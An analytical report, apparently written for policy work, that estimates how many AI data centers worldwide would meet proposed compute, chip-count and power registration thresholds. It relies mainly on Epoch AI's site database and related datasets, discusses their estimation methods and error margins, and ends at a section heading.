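Epoch AI's researchers first look for sites in company announcements, news stories, social media, other firms' databases and Epoch's own older list of GPU clusters. That list already included the OpenAI Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The New York Times alerted the researchers to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same business park.

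Researchers sometimes know only the city or county where a data center is located. They then search satellite images for a building with external cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In Madison County, Mississippi, they saw a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings on it by their similarity to Amazon's in Indiana.

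A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, in which case their combined capacity indicates the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest sites have far less backup capacity than peak power.

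Epoch AI also estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of cooling products to fit a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units and dividing by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW (derived).

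This method works only if the researchers identify the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error would have been harder to notice. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't estimate their power, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

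The last step is to estimate which chips a data center uses and how many it has. Companies occasionally disclose the model or the number. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the model from its data on who owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. The formulas in the previous section then give the number of chips and their computing power.

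### Abilene and the size of the error

Estimates can differ considerably even for a well-documented site. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total facility power of each building at Abilene. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, so the highest is 37 percent above the lowest (derived). Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

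The figure for the whole site seems to be a multiple of the figure for one building. The Epoch AI records give the first two buildings 206 MW of IT power and 254,674 H100e. The current entry for the site lists exactly four times as much of each, 824 MW and 1,018,696 H100e (derived). This is a reasonable shortcut if the buildings share a design, but any error in the first estimate affects all of them and does not average out.

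The chip data for Abilene is also partly estimated. Crusoe, the developer, published a chip count for the site in its 2024 impact report, but a May 2026 record lists 100,800 Nvidia B300s, with both the model and the number marked as estimates. The researchers noticed that the building design was the same but the cooling units were slightly larger, which suggested the same number of servers with slightly more power each. Both that and the timing of sales fit the B300.

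About one in five of Epoch AI's IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, which would be about 20 of the 99 entries (derived). The cooling model was almost exactly right at the only two sites where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. Its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of other reference values, such as estimates from the number of chips. But the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it may do worse at new sites. Product specifications suggest that errors of up to a factor of two are possible.

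Epoch AI's methodology gives no corresponding error rate for H100e, but at most sites the H100e estimate combines the error in the power estimate with the error in the guess about the chips. A count of data centers that meet a compute threshold is therefore less certain than a count of those that meet a power threshold, even if both use the same list.

### What an entry leaves out

The November 27 copy lists 96 sites, each with a country, an IT power figure and a computing figure. Epoch AI names the owner of the chips at 86 of them and the user at 71, and labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

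Several proposed thresholds depend on facts that the database does not record. Its documented fields do not include the building's operator, who may have to file under California's AB 1577. They also leave out network speed, which is needed to check whether a site's chips form a cluster under Executive Order 14110, and the voltage of the grid connection, which matters for NERC's draft criteria. Anyone counting the covered data centers has to make assumptions in place of these facts, for example that all the chips at a site belong to one cluster.

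The datasets can also understate the size of shared buildings. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data, orders 86 sites by their eventual size. In the copy Globaia made on September 4, 2026, the smallest is a SpaceXAI installation in Atlanta with 11,470 H100e and 17 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI occupies only part of the building, and Epoch AI's entry covers only SpaceXAI's chips. Under a law that measures the whole building, the site could be well above 20 MW.

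### Which sites are on the list

Epoch AI mostly adds sites in order of computing capacity, and most of the sites are in the United States. It accepts smaller sites abroad to make the list more balanced globally, so at low thresholds the list may understate the American share. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. Most of the proposals would cover those older sites if they are large enough, so a count from this list will miss some of the sites that would have to register. Most of the proposed power thresholds are below 100 MW, and Epoch AI says its list is missing many data centers under that size, which together could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

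The list has very few Chinese sites. Globaia counted three among the 86 in September and attributed this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI has since studied Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is roughly 78,000 H100e (derived), based on the capacity listed for Colossus 2 in late November, before its latest increase. This is above the executive order's threshold, so China probably has other sites that a worldwide registry would cover but that are missing from the list.

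The number of entries also depends on how Epoch AI groups buildings. Its rule of thumb is that the buildings of one site are less than 10 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of weatherproof tents, traditional data center buildings and colocation facilities, where companies rent space for their equipment. The database lists these as one entry, but they could need several filings under a law that requires one for each facility.

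### Existing sites and planned ones

The 99 entries include sites that are not operating yet. Epoch AI adds a planned site once construction has started and completion seems likely. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, for example, lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at 0 MW and 0 H100e today, with a projected 1,632 MW in early 2028. The public summary does not count these sites separately, so 99 is an upper limit on the existing sites in the database. A count of existing sites has to use each entry's current capacity and exclude those at zero.

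The 99 sites' combined IT power of 15.7 GW seems to include only capacity already operating. In Globaia's September copy, the 86 sites had 13.3 GW at the time and would reach 35.7 GW after all projected construction.

Some of the capacity recorded as current is a forecast whose date has passed. Epoch AI's researchers examined a May 2026 image of the Southgate data center in Melbourne, Australia, and judged that it needed about three more months. They recorded it as operational on August 9, noting that this was an estimate. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, a December 2025 image showed snow in the fan openings of some cooling units, which suggested that those units were off. The researchers expected the upgrade to be finished by January 3 and recorded the full capacity from then on.

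These estimates are sensible, but construction can take longer than expected. Epoch AI predicted in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that Prometheus would reach 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. On November 30 it had 676 MW of IT power, or at most about 950 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 (derived). Abilene, which was due to reach 1 GW in July, has about 1,150 MW at the same PUE.

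Entries can also change quickly. Epoch AI's data listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 27 and at 1,246 MW three days later. Prometheus rose by at least 200 MW over the same period, since it was not among the five largest sites in the earlier copy and the fifth had 473 MW. These two increases account for at least 500 MW of the roughly 600 MW added to the total, which leaves little for the three new entries (derived). An increase in the number of entries is therefore weak evidence of how many large sites have opened, and any count needs to include the date of the copy it used because the entries change so quickly.

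### How much of the world the list covers

Coverage is the share of the world's deployed AI computing capacity located at the listed sites. Epoch AI calculates it by comparing the capacity in the database with its own estimate of all AI chips sold.

The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By the end of March 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million of 20.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The August count in the table comes from Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, and the other figures come from Epoch AI's updates and the copies described above.

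| Date | Sites listed | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| August 4, 2026 | 75 | Not given |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| November 6, 2026 | Not given | 45% (90% interval: 30% to 78%) |
| November 27, 2026 | 96 | Not given |
| November 30, 2026 | 99 | Not given |

Much of the increase after March probably came from finding sites that already existed. Globaia's September copy puts the 86 sites at 9.1 million H100e in total on April 1, 2026, compared with the 5.2 million Epoch AI had counted for March 31. Against the same world total of 20.2 million, that would raise coverage from 26 to 45 percent (derived). The comparison is rough because Globaia assumes that capacity grows steadily between observations, so it counts some chips before their buildings opened. Epoch AI may also have revised its estimates for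 sites already on the list. Still, a spring count of existing sites would have missed many that are now on the list.

From September to early November, coverage rose by only one percentage point. One reason is that the world total keeps growing, so Epoch AI has to keep adding capacity to the list just to stay at 45 percent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

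The interval of 30 to 78 percent is so wide that, if all the uncertainty were in the world total, that total could be anywhere from 42 percent below Epoch AI's central estimate to 50 percent above it (derived). The database covers an estimated 45 percent of capacity but probably a much smaller share of sites, because Epoch AI adds the largest ones first and the missing capacity is likely to be spread over many smaller ones.

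### The older list of GPU clusters

Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset includes much smaller installations. It has over 500 entries and covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI has deprecated it and sends readers to the newer database.

Its researchers relied on published reports and did not measure sites from satellite images. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract cluster names from the articles, and then looked up each cluster by hand. They also used existing lists of supercomputers and the websites of companies that rent out GPUs. Clusters that nobody had written about were therefore unlikely to be included.

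The minimum size for inclusion changed over time. Clusters that opened by the end of 2024 needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest known cluster on the day they opened. For later clusters, Epoch AI sets a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind the dataset, instead gives a minimum of 2,000 H100 equivalents for March 2025 and less than 1,000 before August 2024. The number of small clusters listed for each year partly reflects these changes.

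Counting the dataset's rows would also give too high a number. The version used for the paper had 825 entries, but the analysis included only 470. The researchers removed 113 planned clusters, 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that might not be single clusters, and 15 whose existence was too uncertain. Most of the other 99 were below the minimum size.

Coverage varies widely by company and chip. The dataset had about 43 percent of Meta's H100s, under 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It had less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips, which Google mostly kept for itself and had little reason to publicise. Epoch AI believes the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but that is hard to verify for cluster sizes because the dataset lacks nearly all the chips of Google, one of the largest owners.

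For China, the public version leaves out names and rounds each value to one significant figure. Epoch AI keeps the details private to protect its sources. According to the paper, Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have been redacted or replaced with malware. Because of the rounding, a cluster listed at 1e20 operations per second could have anything from 0.95e20 to 1.5e20 (derived), so it may or may not reach the executive order's threshold.

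Despite these problems, the dataset is useful for estimating how many small clusters there are for each large one. The newer database has too few small sites for this estimate.

### Chip sales and chip owners

Epoch AI also estimates how many chips exist and who has them, but not where they are. Its Chip Sales dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The coverage estimate takes its world total from this dataset.

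The Chip Owners dataset divides the world's AI computing capacity among the companies that own it. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A third dataset, Chip Users, estimates how much computing five leading AI developers use, regardless of who owns the chips.

These figures help with a registry of owners because they show which companies are certain to be far above any threshold, but they don't show how many sites each company has. A company with 100,000 H100e could have one site above the executive order's threshold or twenty sites far below it.

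The datasets are not fully independent of the site list. Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI's chips from its study of SpaceXAI's data centers, and Amazon's chips partly from its study of Amazon's data centers. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the independent parts of Chip Owners to infer the chips at a site. But if one estimate came from the other, agreement between a company's total and its listed sites is weak evidence that the list is complete.

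### Other inventories

The Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to submit their machines. China stopped submitting any in 2022, and commercial AI companies have little obligation to take part. The list is most useful for finding government and university machines. Its power figures are averages during a benchmark test. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that peak power was about 1.5 times as high, so a machine listed at 14 MW could exceed a 20 MW threshold (derived).

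The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a database of data centers that is not open for public analysis. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the firm's published rankings group together several Google campuses around Columbus, Ohio, with an estimated total of over 1 GW, including about 500 MW for AI. A registry could list these campuses as one entry or several, depending on how it defines a site, and a threshold for AI computing would apply to only about half the power.

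The most useful source on operators outside the United States is a dataset of 775 data center projects in 123 countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled it for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* to find out which governments could regulate these projects through the companies that run them. In 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. Their standard question was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects", and this wording probably favoured projects that governments had promoted.

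They found that American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment value. They could not identify any operator for 53 percent of the projects, which accounted for 36 percent of the value. A foreign registry that holds operators responsible would therefore first have to identify many of them.

The dataset is much less useful for counting sites above a threshold. Most entries lack a chip count or a figure for computing capacity, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a substitute. They also included planned projects, and one project can contain several facilities. Their definition of an operator is also broader than California's, because it includes companies that provide cloud services without running the building.

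## Sites above compute and chip-count thresholds

At least 46 operating sites worldwide, 40 of them in the United States, have enough AI chips to reach 1e20 operations per second, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. At twice that threshold, the worldwide count falls to 32, and only two sites have at least 1 million H100 equivalents. These counts come from Epoch AI's list, which covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so each is a minimum.

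### The count

The count takes the latest available estimate of each operating site's current capacity and compares it with each threshold. The estimates come from Epoch AI data of several dates:

- For the six largest sites, the capacities are those Epoch AI gave on November 27 or Epoch AI gave on November 30, 2026.
- Six more come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to the database, with entries from October 19 to November 6.
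- Twenty smaller sites come from the copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) made on September 4.
- The other 24 come from a site-by-site table that Epoch AI published on June 11. The count leaves out one row of that table, "TEST for cooling quantities", because it duplicates Google's Omaha site.

Of the 99 entries on the list, 56 are operating sites with individual figures in these sets. The other 43 are planned or lack such a figure. The June figures are the least reliable part of the count, since some of those sites have probably grown and Epoch AI may have revised others downward.

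The table sorts the 56 sites by current capacity (derived).

| Current H100e | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 2: Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene | 0 |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 4: Amazon New Carlisle, Google Pryor (North), Meta Prometheus, Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 24: Amazon Madison and Ridgeland; Anthropic Lake Mariner; Colossus 1; CoreWeave Denton; Google Arcola, Columbus, Council Bluffs (East), Lancaster, Lincoln, Midlothian, New Albany, Omaha, Papillion and The Dalles; Meta Aiken, Hillsboro 2, Jeffersonville, Kuna, Los Lunas and Temple; Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, Goodyear and Project Osmium | 2: DayOne Nusajaya (Malaysia), Google Waltham Cross (Britain) |
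| 50,500 to 100,000 | 10: Core42 Lake Mariner; CoreWeave Chester and Marble; Google Mesa and Storey County; Meta Gallatin and Sarpy; Microsoft SAT40; Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey; STACK NVA02 | 4: CoreWeave Norway, Huawei Horinger and Wuhu (China), Oracle Batam (Indonesia) |
| 10,000 to 50,500 | 6: CoreWeave Dalton, Google Red Oak, Microsoft SAT14, SpaceXAI Atlanta, Stream Phoenix, Vantage TX1 | 4: Alibaba Zhangbei and Envision Galaxy Ulanqab (China), Southgate Melbourne (Australia), Start Campus Sines (Portugal) |

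Adding the rows from the top down gives the minimum registry size at each threshold, counted as sites (derived).

| Threshold, H100e | FLOP/s | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.0e21 | 2 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 9.9e20 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 2.0e20 | 30 | 32 |
| 50,500 | 1.0e20 | 40 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 2.0e19 | 46 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 2.0e18 | 46 | 56 |
| 16 | 3.2e16 | 46 | 56 |

The last three rows are identical because the list includes no site smaller than 11,470 H100e, so they are almost no use for estimating how many sites a registry would have at those thresholds.

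### Three sites worked through

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 H100e. At 1.979e15 operations per second per H100e, that is 2.02e21 operations per second, about 20 times the executive order's threshold of 1e20. The site passed the threshold in September 2025, when its first building opened with 127,000 H100e. It reached 509,000 H100e in May 2026 and 764,000 in September.

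The evidence for the last step is weaker. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimated, by comparing their progress with that of an earlier building, that they would be ready by early November, and recorded them as operational on November 1. If they are late, Abilene has 764,000 H100e and Colossus 2 is the only site above 1 million.

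CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has a building in southern Norway with an estimated computing capacity almost exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) gives it 42 MW of IT power and 1.00e20 operations per second. The researchers assumed that CoreWeave leases the whole building and that the chips are Nvidia B200s. In Globaia's copy, this works out to 20,096 chips, or 50,773 H100e, which is half a percent above the threshold.

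Satellite images can't show whether the Norwegian building is above the threshold. It would fall below with 0.2 MW less power, or if it held B300s, Nvidia's newer model, because Epoch AI credits them with slightly less 8-bit speed per megawatt. CoreWeave's B300 site in Dalton, Georgia, has about 1,151 H100e per megawatt, and at that ratio the Norwegian building would have 48,400 H100e (derived).

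SpaceXAI's installation in Atlanta is well below the threshold, and estimating its compute requires less guesswork. Business Insider reported that documents submitted to the county development authority list 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The A100s are slower and add only about 470 H100e, for a total of about 11,470. That is 2.3e19 operations per second, less than a quarter of the threshold (derived). The opening date is uncertain, but this doesn't affect a count of existing sites.

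### How far the count could be off

Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power is a factor of 1.4, and twelve of the 56 sites are that close to the executive order's threshold, six above it and six below. If the errors are random, they should roughly cancel out. If they all went in the same direction, the worldwide count would be 40 or 52 instead of 46, and the American count would be 36 or 44 (derived).

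A wrong guess about which chips a site uses can cause a larger error. Epoch AI's June table gave Alibaba's Zhangbei site 130,000 H100e. Epoch now thinks the site uses H20s and has lowered the estimate to 32,000. On November 6, it also cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing its assumptions about the chips, although the estimated power fell by only 2 MW. The new Wuhu estimate is just 5 percent above the threshold.

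Missing sites are a bigger problem than errors in the estimates. The 56 sites add up to about 11.6 million H100e, while Globaia's copy had 13.9 million for 86 sites in September. The count is therefore missing at least 2.3 million H100e (derived), either because it omits sites or because sites with June figures have grown.

Some of the omitted sites are probably among four American ones that Epoch AI, in June, expected to open by August, each with roughly 100,000 H100e or more: CoreWeave's Helios, Google's Goodnight and Kansas City East, and Meta's Rosemount. If all four opened, the American count would be 44 at the executive order's threshold and 34 at 100,000 H100e.

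At most 83 of the 99 listed sites are above 1e20 (derived). This excludes the ten in the bottom row of the table of sites and another six that Epoch AI's June schedule had opening after November. It assumes that those six did not open early and that the ten have not grown past the threshold. So between 46 and 83 of the listed sites meet the executive order's threshold, as do an unknown number of unlisted sites.

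The count at 500,000 H100e is more certain but not exact. In June, Epoch AI expected Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi to have 510,000 H100e by September and DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia to have 490,000 by October. Neither was among the five largest on November 27, when the fifth had 637,000. One or both could still be above 500,000, which would make the count seven or eight.

Epoch AI must also have revised its estimate for Meta's Prometheus, because the site was listed at 760,000 H100e in the June table, was missing from the top five on November 27, and reappeared three days later at 770,000.

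The wording of the rule affects the count about as much as these errors do. About 31 of the counted sites would qualify if the executive order's limit meant 16-bit speed (about 101,000 H100s), and 55 would qualify if it meant 8-bit speed with sparsity (25,300 H100s). These figures assume that changing the number format speeds up other chips as much as it does the H100, which is only roughly true (derived).

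### Where the list runs out

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes American sites only if they will have at least roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete. At the H100e-per-MW ratios of today's five largest sites, 100 MW supports 79,000 to 124,000 H100e (derived). The executive order's threshold is below that range, so an American site with 60,000 H100e and no plans to expand could be missing from the database because it is too small.

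The data fit this explanation. Small computing sites normally outnumber large ones, but the count has 14 sites between 50,500 and 100,000 H100e and only ten between 10,000 and 50,500, even though the second range is proportionally much wider. The count is most informative at 100,000 H100e and above. At 50,500 it is a valid minimum but a low one, and at 10,000 it is close to useless.

For the thresholds of 16 and 1,000 H100e, the only better source is Epoch AI's older GPU Clusters dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* analyzed 470 clusters from it, and probably nearly all of them have more than 16 H100e. This suggests that MIRI's treaty threshold of 16 H100e would have covered several hundred clusters worldwide by March 2025.

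Even 470 is not a strict minimum for the number of clusters that exist today. The dataset has columns for a cluster's closing date and its replacement, so some of the 470 may be gone, and two rows may describe successive stages of the same machine. There is no separate total for the 1,000 H100e threshold, because an unknown share of the 470 are older clusters below that size. The defensible minimum at that threshold is still the 56 sites on the newer list, which is certainly far too low.

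The dataset also does not provide a comparable American count. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the dataset in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. These shares cannot be converted into counts, because a country with a few very large clusters can have a large share of performance but a small share of entries.

A count of existing data centers also has to exclude the planned sites in the dataset. The largest entry is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with an estimated 20 million H100 equivalents. Another is a rumored Meta campus of the same size, which Epoch AI rates as unlikely.

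### Sites and single clusters

The executive order applied to clusters with fast network links in a single data center, not to sites. Epoch AI's list doesn't record network speed, so it can't show whether a site holds such a cluster. Epoch AI says a site's buildings "may or may not be networked together" and that companies can run many jobs at a site in parallel or divide the site among several users.

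The "Single cluster?" column in the GPU Clusters dataset records a judgment rather than a measurement. A possible third building in Ellendale, North Dakota, is marked "Yes", although according to the accompanying note it is unclear whether all the chips will be connected. The dataset does not record network speed.

Building sizes offer a partial test. Chips in the same building are much more likely to share a fast network than chips spread over a campus, so a site where one building exceeds 1e20 operations per second probably contains a qualifying cluster. In a check of 16 smaller sites from Globaia's copy that were above the threshold, 11 had at least one such building (derived). The other five, with capacities as of September, were:

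- Meta's Hillsboro 2 site in Oregon, with four buildings of about 31,000 H100e each
- Google's Papillion site in Nebraska, with one building of 21,000 and two that average 40,000
- Microsoft's SAT40 site in San Antonio, with two buildings of about 32,000 each
- Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, with 40,000 in two buildings and 44,000 in a third
- Huawei's Horinger site, with four buildings of 23,000 to 44,000 each

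Hillsboro 2 has nearly two and a half times the threshold in total, but none of its buildings reaches it alone. If the buildings at these five sites are not linked, or if "a single data center" means one building, the sites would not count. For a rule about single clusters, the count of 46 probably includes some sites that should not qualify, perhaps a third of the smaller ones. The count is still likely too low overall because so many sites are missing.

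Defining a "data center" as one building could exempt some larger sites too. Each building at Abilene is well above the threshold, but the first seven buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site average about 43,000 H100e each (300,000 ÷ 7, derived). None of them would have to register under that definition, even though the site as a whole is one of the largest in the world. A rule that covers a whole campus under common control avoids this result.

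How Epoch AI divides sites can also add entries. In June, it listed Lake Mariner in New York State once, with 110,000 H100e used by Anthropic and by G42, an Emirati technology company. It now has separate entries for Anthropic and Core42, a subsidiary of G42. Both are above 1e20, so the campus counts twice. This makes sense if the tenants run separate clusters, which seems likely, but a registry of campuses would need only one entry.

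### Counting chips instead of computing capacity

A rule that counted physical chips would produce a different list. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, has older chips, an estimated 446,861 of Google's own processors, called TPUs, from three versions that were in place by August 2024. Together they provide 100,556 H100e, or about 0.23 per chip. The Norwegian building's 20,096 B200s provide 50,773 H100e, or 2.53 per chip, which is about 11 times as much (derived).

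| Site | Physical chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | 446,861 | 100,556 | 0.23 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 20,096 | 50,773 | 2.53 |

If a law required registration at 50,500 chips of any kind, Papillion would have almost nine times the threshold and the Norwegian building less than half of it. But Papillion has only twice the Norwegian building's computing capacity, measured in H100e.

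Counting physical chips instead of H100e would make the registry much smaller. Among the 22 sites in Globaia's September copy with the smallest planned final size, 17 had at least 50,500 H100e in operation, but only eight had that many physical chips (derived). Those eight were five Google sites, a Meta site with H100s, and two Chinese sites. The ten sites that would drop out all use Nvidia chips, mostly from the company's latest generations. The only addition would be Zhangbei, which has 213,211 H20s but falls short of the executive order's threshold.

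A plain chip count would cover many sites with older or weaker chips and miss newer sites with more computing capacity. It would be easier to check than a compute threshold, since an inspector could count chips without looking up their speed. MIRI's treaty accounts for differences in chip speed by stating its limit in H100-equivalents, which requires the authority to keep a table of the speeds of all chip models.

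### Planned capacity

The counts so far exclude capacity still under construction. Some proposals also cover planned capacity, and a rule that did so would include nearly every site on the list. In Globaia's September copy, 81 of the 86 sites would have at least 50,500 H100e when complete, and 72 would have at least 100,000 (derived). Their total capacity would rise from 13.9 million H100e to 64 million by the start of 2030.

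The change is even greater among the largest sites. At least ten would have 1 million H100e or more, compared with two today. Nine of them are in the United States, and the other is OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which G42 owns. Epoch AI projects in its June table that the UAE site will have 2 million H100e in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin and OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico would probably bring the total to 12, judging by their planned power of 2,263 and 1,750 MW (derived).

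One of the ten is not yet operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) reports that the site had no power online in July and would eventually have 3.6 million H100e. It has the same chip owner and user as the Abilene site, but Epoch AI counts the two separately because they are 20 kilometres apart. Outside the United States, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects 265,000 H100e for a site that was under construction in August and due to open in the last quarter of 2026. If it opens on schedule, it will open at five times the executive order's threshold.

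These projections are much less reliable than the current figures. On October 30, Epoch AI cut its projection for the QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e after changing its assumption about which chips the site will use. In June it had expected the site to open in mid-November with 990,000 H100e, which would have made it the third largest in the world. It was not among the top five at the end of that month. Even an error of that size usually doesn't change the answer to whether a site will pass 1e20, because most of the planned sites are far above the threshold.

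## Sites above power thresholds

At least 68 operating AI sites worldwide, 58 of them in the United States, have 20 MW or more of IT power. At least 39 have 100 MW or more, and only two have 1,000 MW or more. A power threshold without an AI test would cover more sites, because ordinary cloud, storage and cryptocurrency data centers also use megawatts of power. The number of additional sites is uncertain but probably large. The European Union and California already have such thresholds in law, yet of the 70 operating AI sites identifiable from Epoch AI's data, one is in the European Union and none is in California.

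### AI sites at each threshold

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's copy of November 30, 2026, have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The five largest have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28 percent of the total, and the other 94 average 120 MW (derived). That average includes planned sites with no power yet, so the typical operating site is somewhat larger.

The count combines figures of different dates:

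- The five largest sites have the capacities in Epoch AI's November 30 copy.
- Another 56 come from the copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia made on September 4. They are a different 56 from the set in the previous section, though the two overlap.
- Eight more sites had a computing figure in the previous section but have no power figure here. Dividing their H100e by 1,930, the highest ratio per megawatt at any operating site in Globaia's copy, gives the least power they could have. Seven have at least 52 MW, and Huawei's Wuhu site has at least 27 MW.

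The table omits the seventieth site, Envision Galaxy's in Ulanqab, China, because the site is too small for this conversion to show whether it exceeds a power threshold. Anthropic's part of Lake Mariner in New York State had 42 MW in September but has since passed 100,000 H100e, so it counts as above 50 MW.

Facility power in the table is IT power multiplied by 1.2 at sites whose chips belong to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, and by 1.4 elsewhere. Both ratios are Epoch AI's defaults, but applying the lower one to all four companies is an assumption. Every figure is a minimum number of operating sites (derived).

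| Threshold, MW | IT power: United States | IT power: world | Facility power: United States | Facility power: world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 69 | 59 | 69 |
| 20 | 58 | 68 | 59 | 69 |
| 25 | 58 | 68 | 58 | 68 |
| 50 | 55 | 61 | 56 | 64 |
| 100 | 36 | 39 | 40 | 45 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the American proposals define their thresholds in terms closer to facility power than to IT power. H.R. 9183, which covers AI sites above 50 MW, would therefore cover at least 56 sites. The bills with thresholds of 20 and 25 MW would cover at least 59 and 58 AI sites, respectively, plus any other data centers above those sizes. The 100 MW threshold of H.R. 9340 would cover at least 40.

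The first three rows barely differ, but they are little help in estimating the real number of small sites, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out American sites that will stay small. The small sites it does list are mostly early stages of bigger projects or exceptions to this rule.

Five of the sites in Globaia's copy were due to open after November 30, and Meta's Hyperion still has no power. If none of the five opened early, at most 93 of the 99 entries are operating. The number of listed sites that meet a 10 MW threshold is therefore between 69 and 93. At 100 MW, it is between 39 and about 70, because 22 of the operating sites are known to be below that (derived).

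The number of sites above 500 MW falls within a much narrower range. The fifth-largest site had 473 MW on November 27. A sixth site could have passed 500 MW by November 30, but the total grew too little over those three days for many sites to have done so.

Errors in the estimates matter more at 1,000 MW because so few sites are above that threshold. Amazon's New Carlisle exceeds it by only 4 percent. Colossus 2 would fall below it if its figure were too high by Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, and Abilene would pass it if its figure were too low by the same factor. The true count could therefore be anywhere from zero to three. At 100 MW, ten sites are below the threshold but within that margin, and five are above it but within the margin. The count of 39 would fall to 34 if all the estimates were too high by that factor, or rise to 49 if all were too low (derived).

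### A check against the compute count

Globaia's copy also adds 14 operating sites to the previous section's count of sites above the threshold of 1e20 operations per second, including Meta's sites in Huntsville, Alabama, and Cheyenne, Wyoming. It puts Google's Red Oak site well above the threshold, at 108,000 H100e, rather than below it. The minimum therefore rises from 46 to 61 sites worldwide, and from 40 to 54 in the United States (derived).

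A threshold of 50 MW of IT power covers almost the same sites as the 2023 executive order's threshold of 1e20 operations per second. Both cover 61 sites worldwide, though the 50 MW threshold covers one more in the United States. The two lists differ by four sites. Alibaba's Zhangbei site and the Stream Phoenix site in Arizona are above 50 MW but have too little computing to reach 1e20. CoreWeave's Norwegian building reaches 1e20 on only 42 MW, and Wuhu reaches it but has no firm power figure. For today's AI sites, a 50 MW threshold is a decent substitute for the executive order's and is far easier to check. It will become a worse substitute as newer chips fit more computing into each megawatt.

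### One site, several answers

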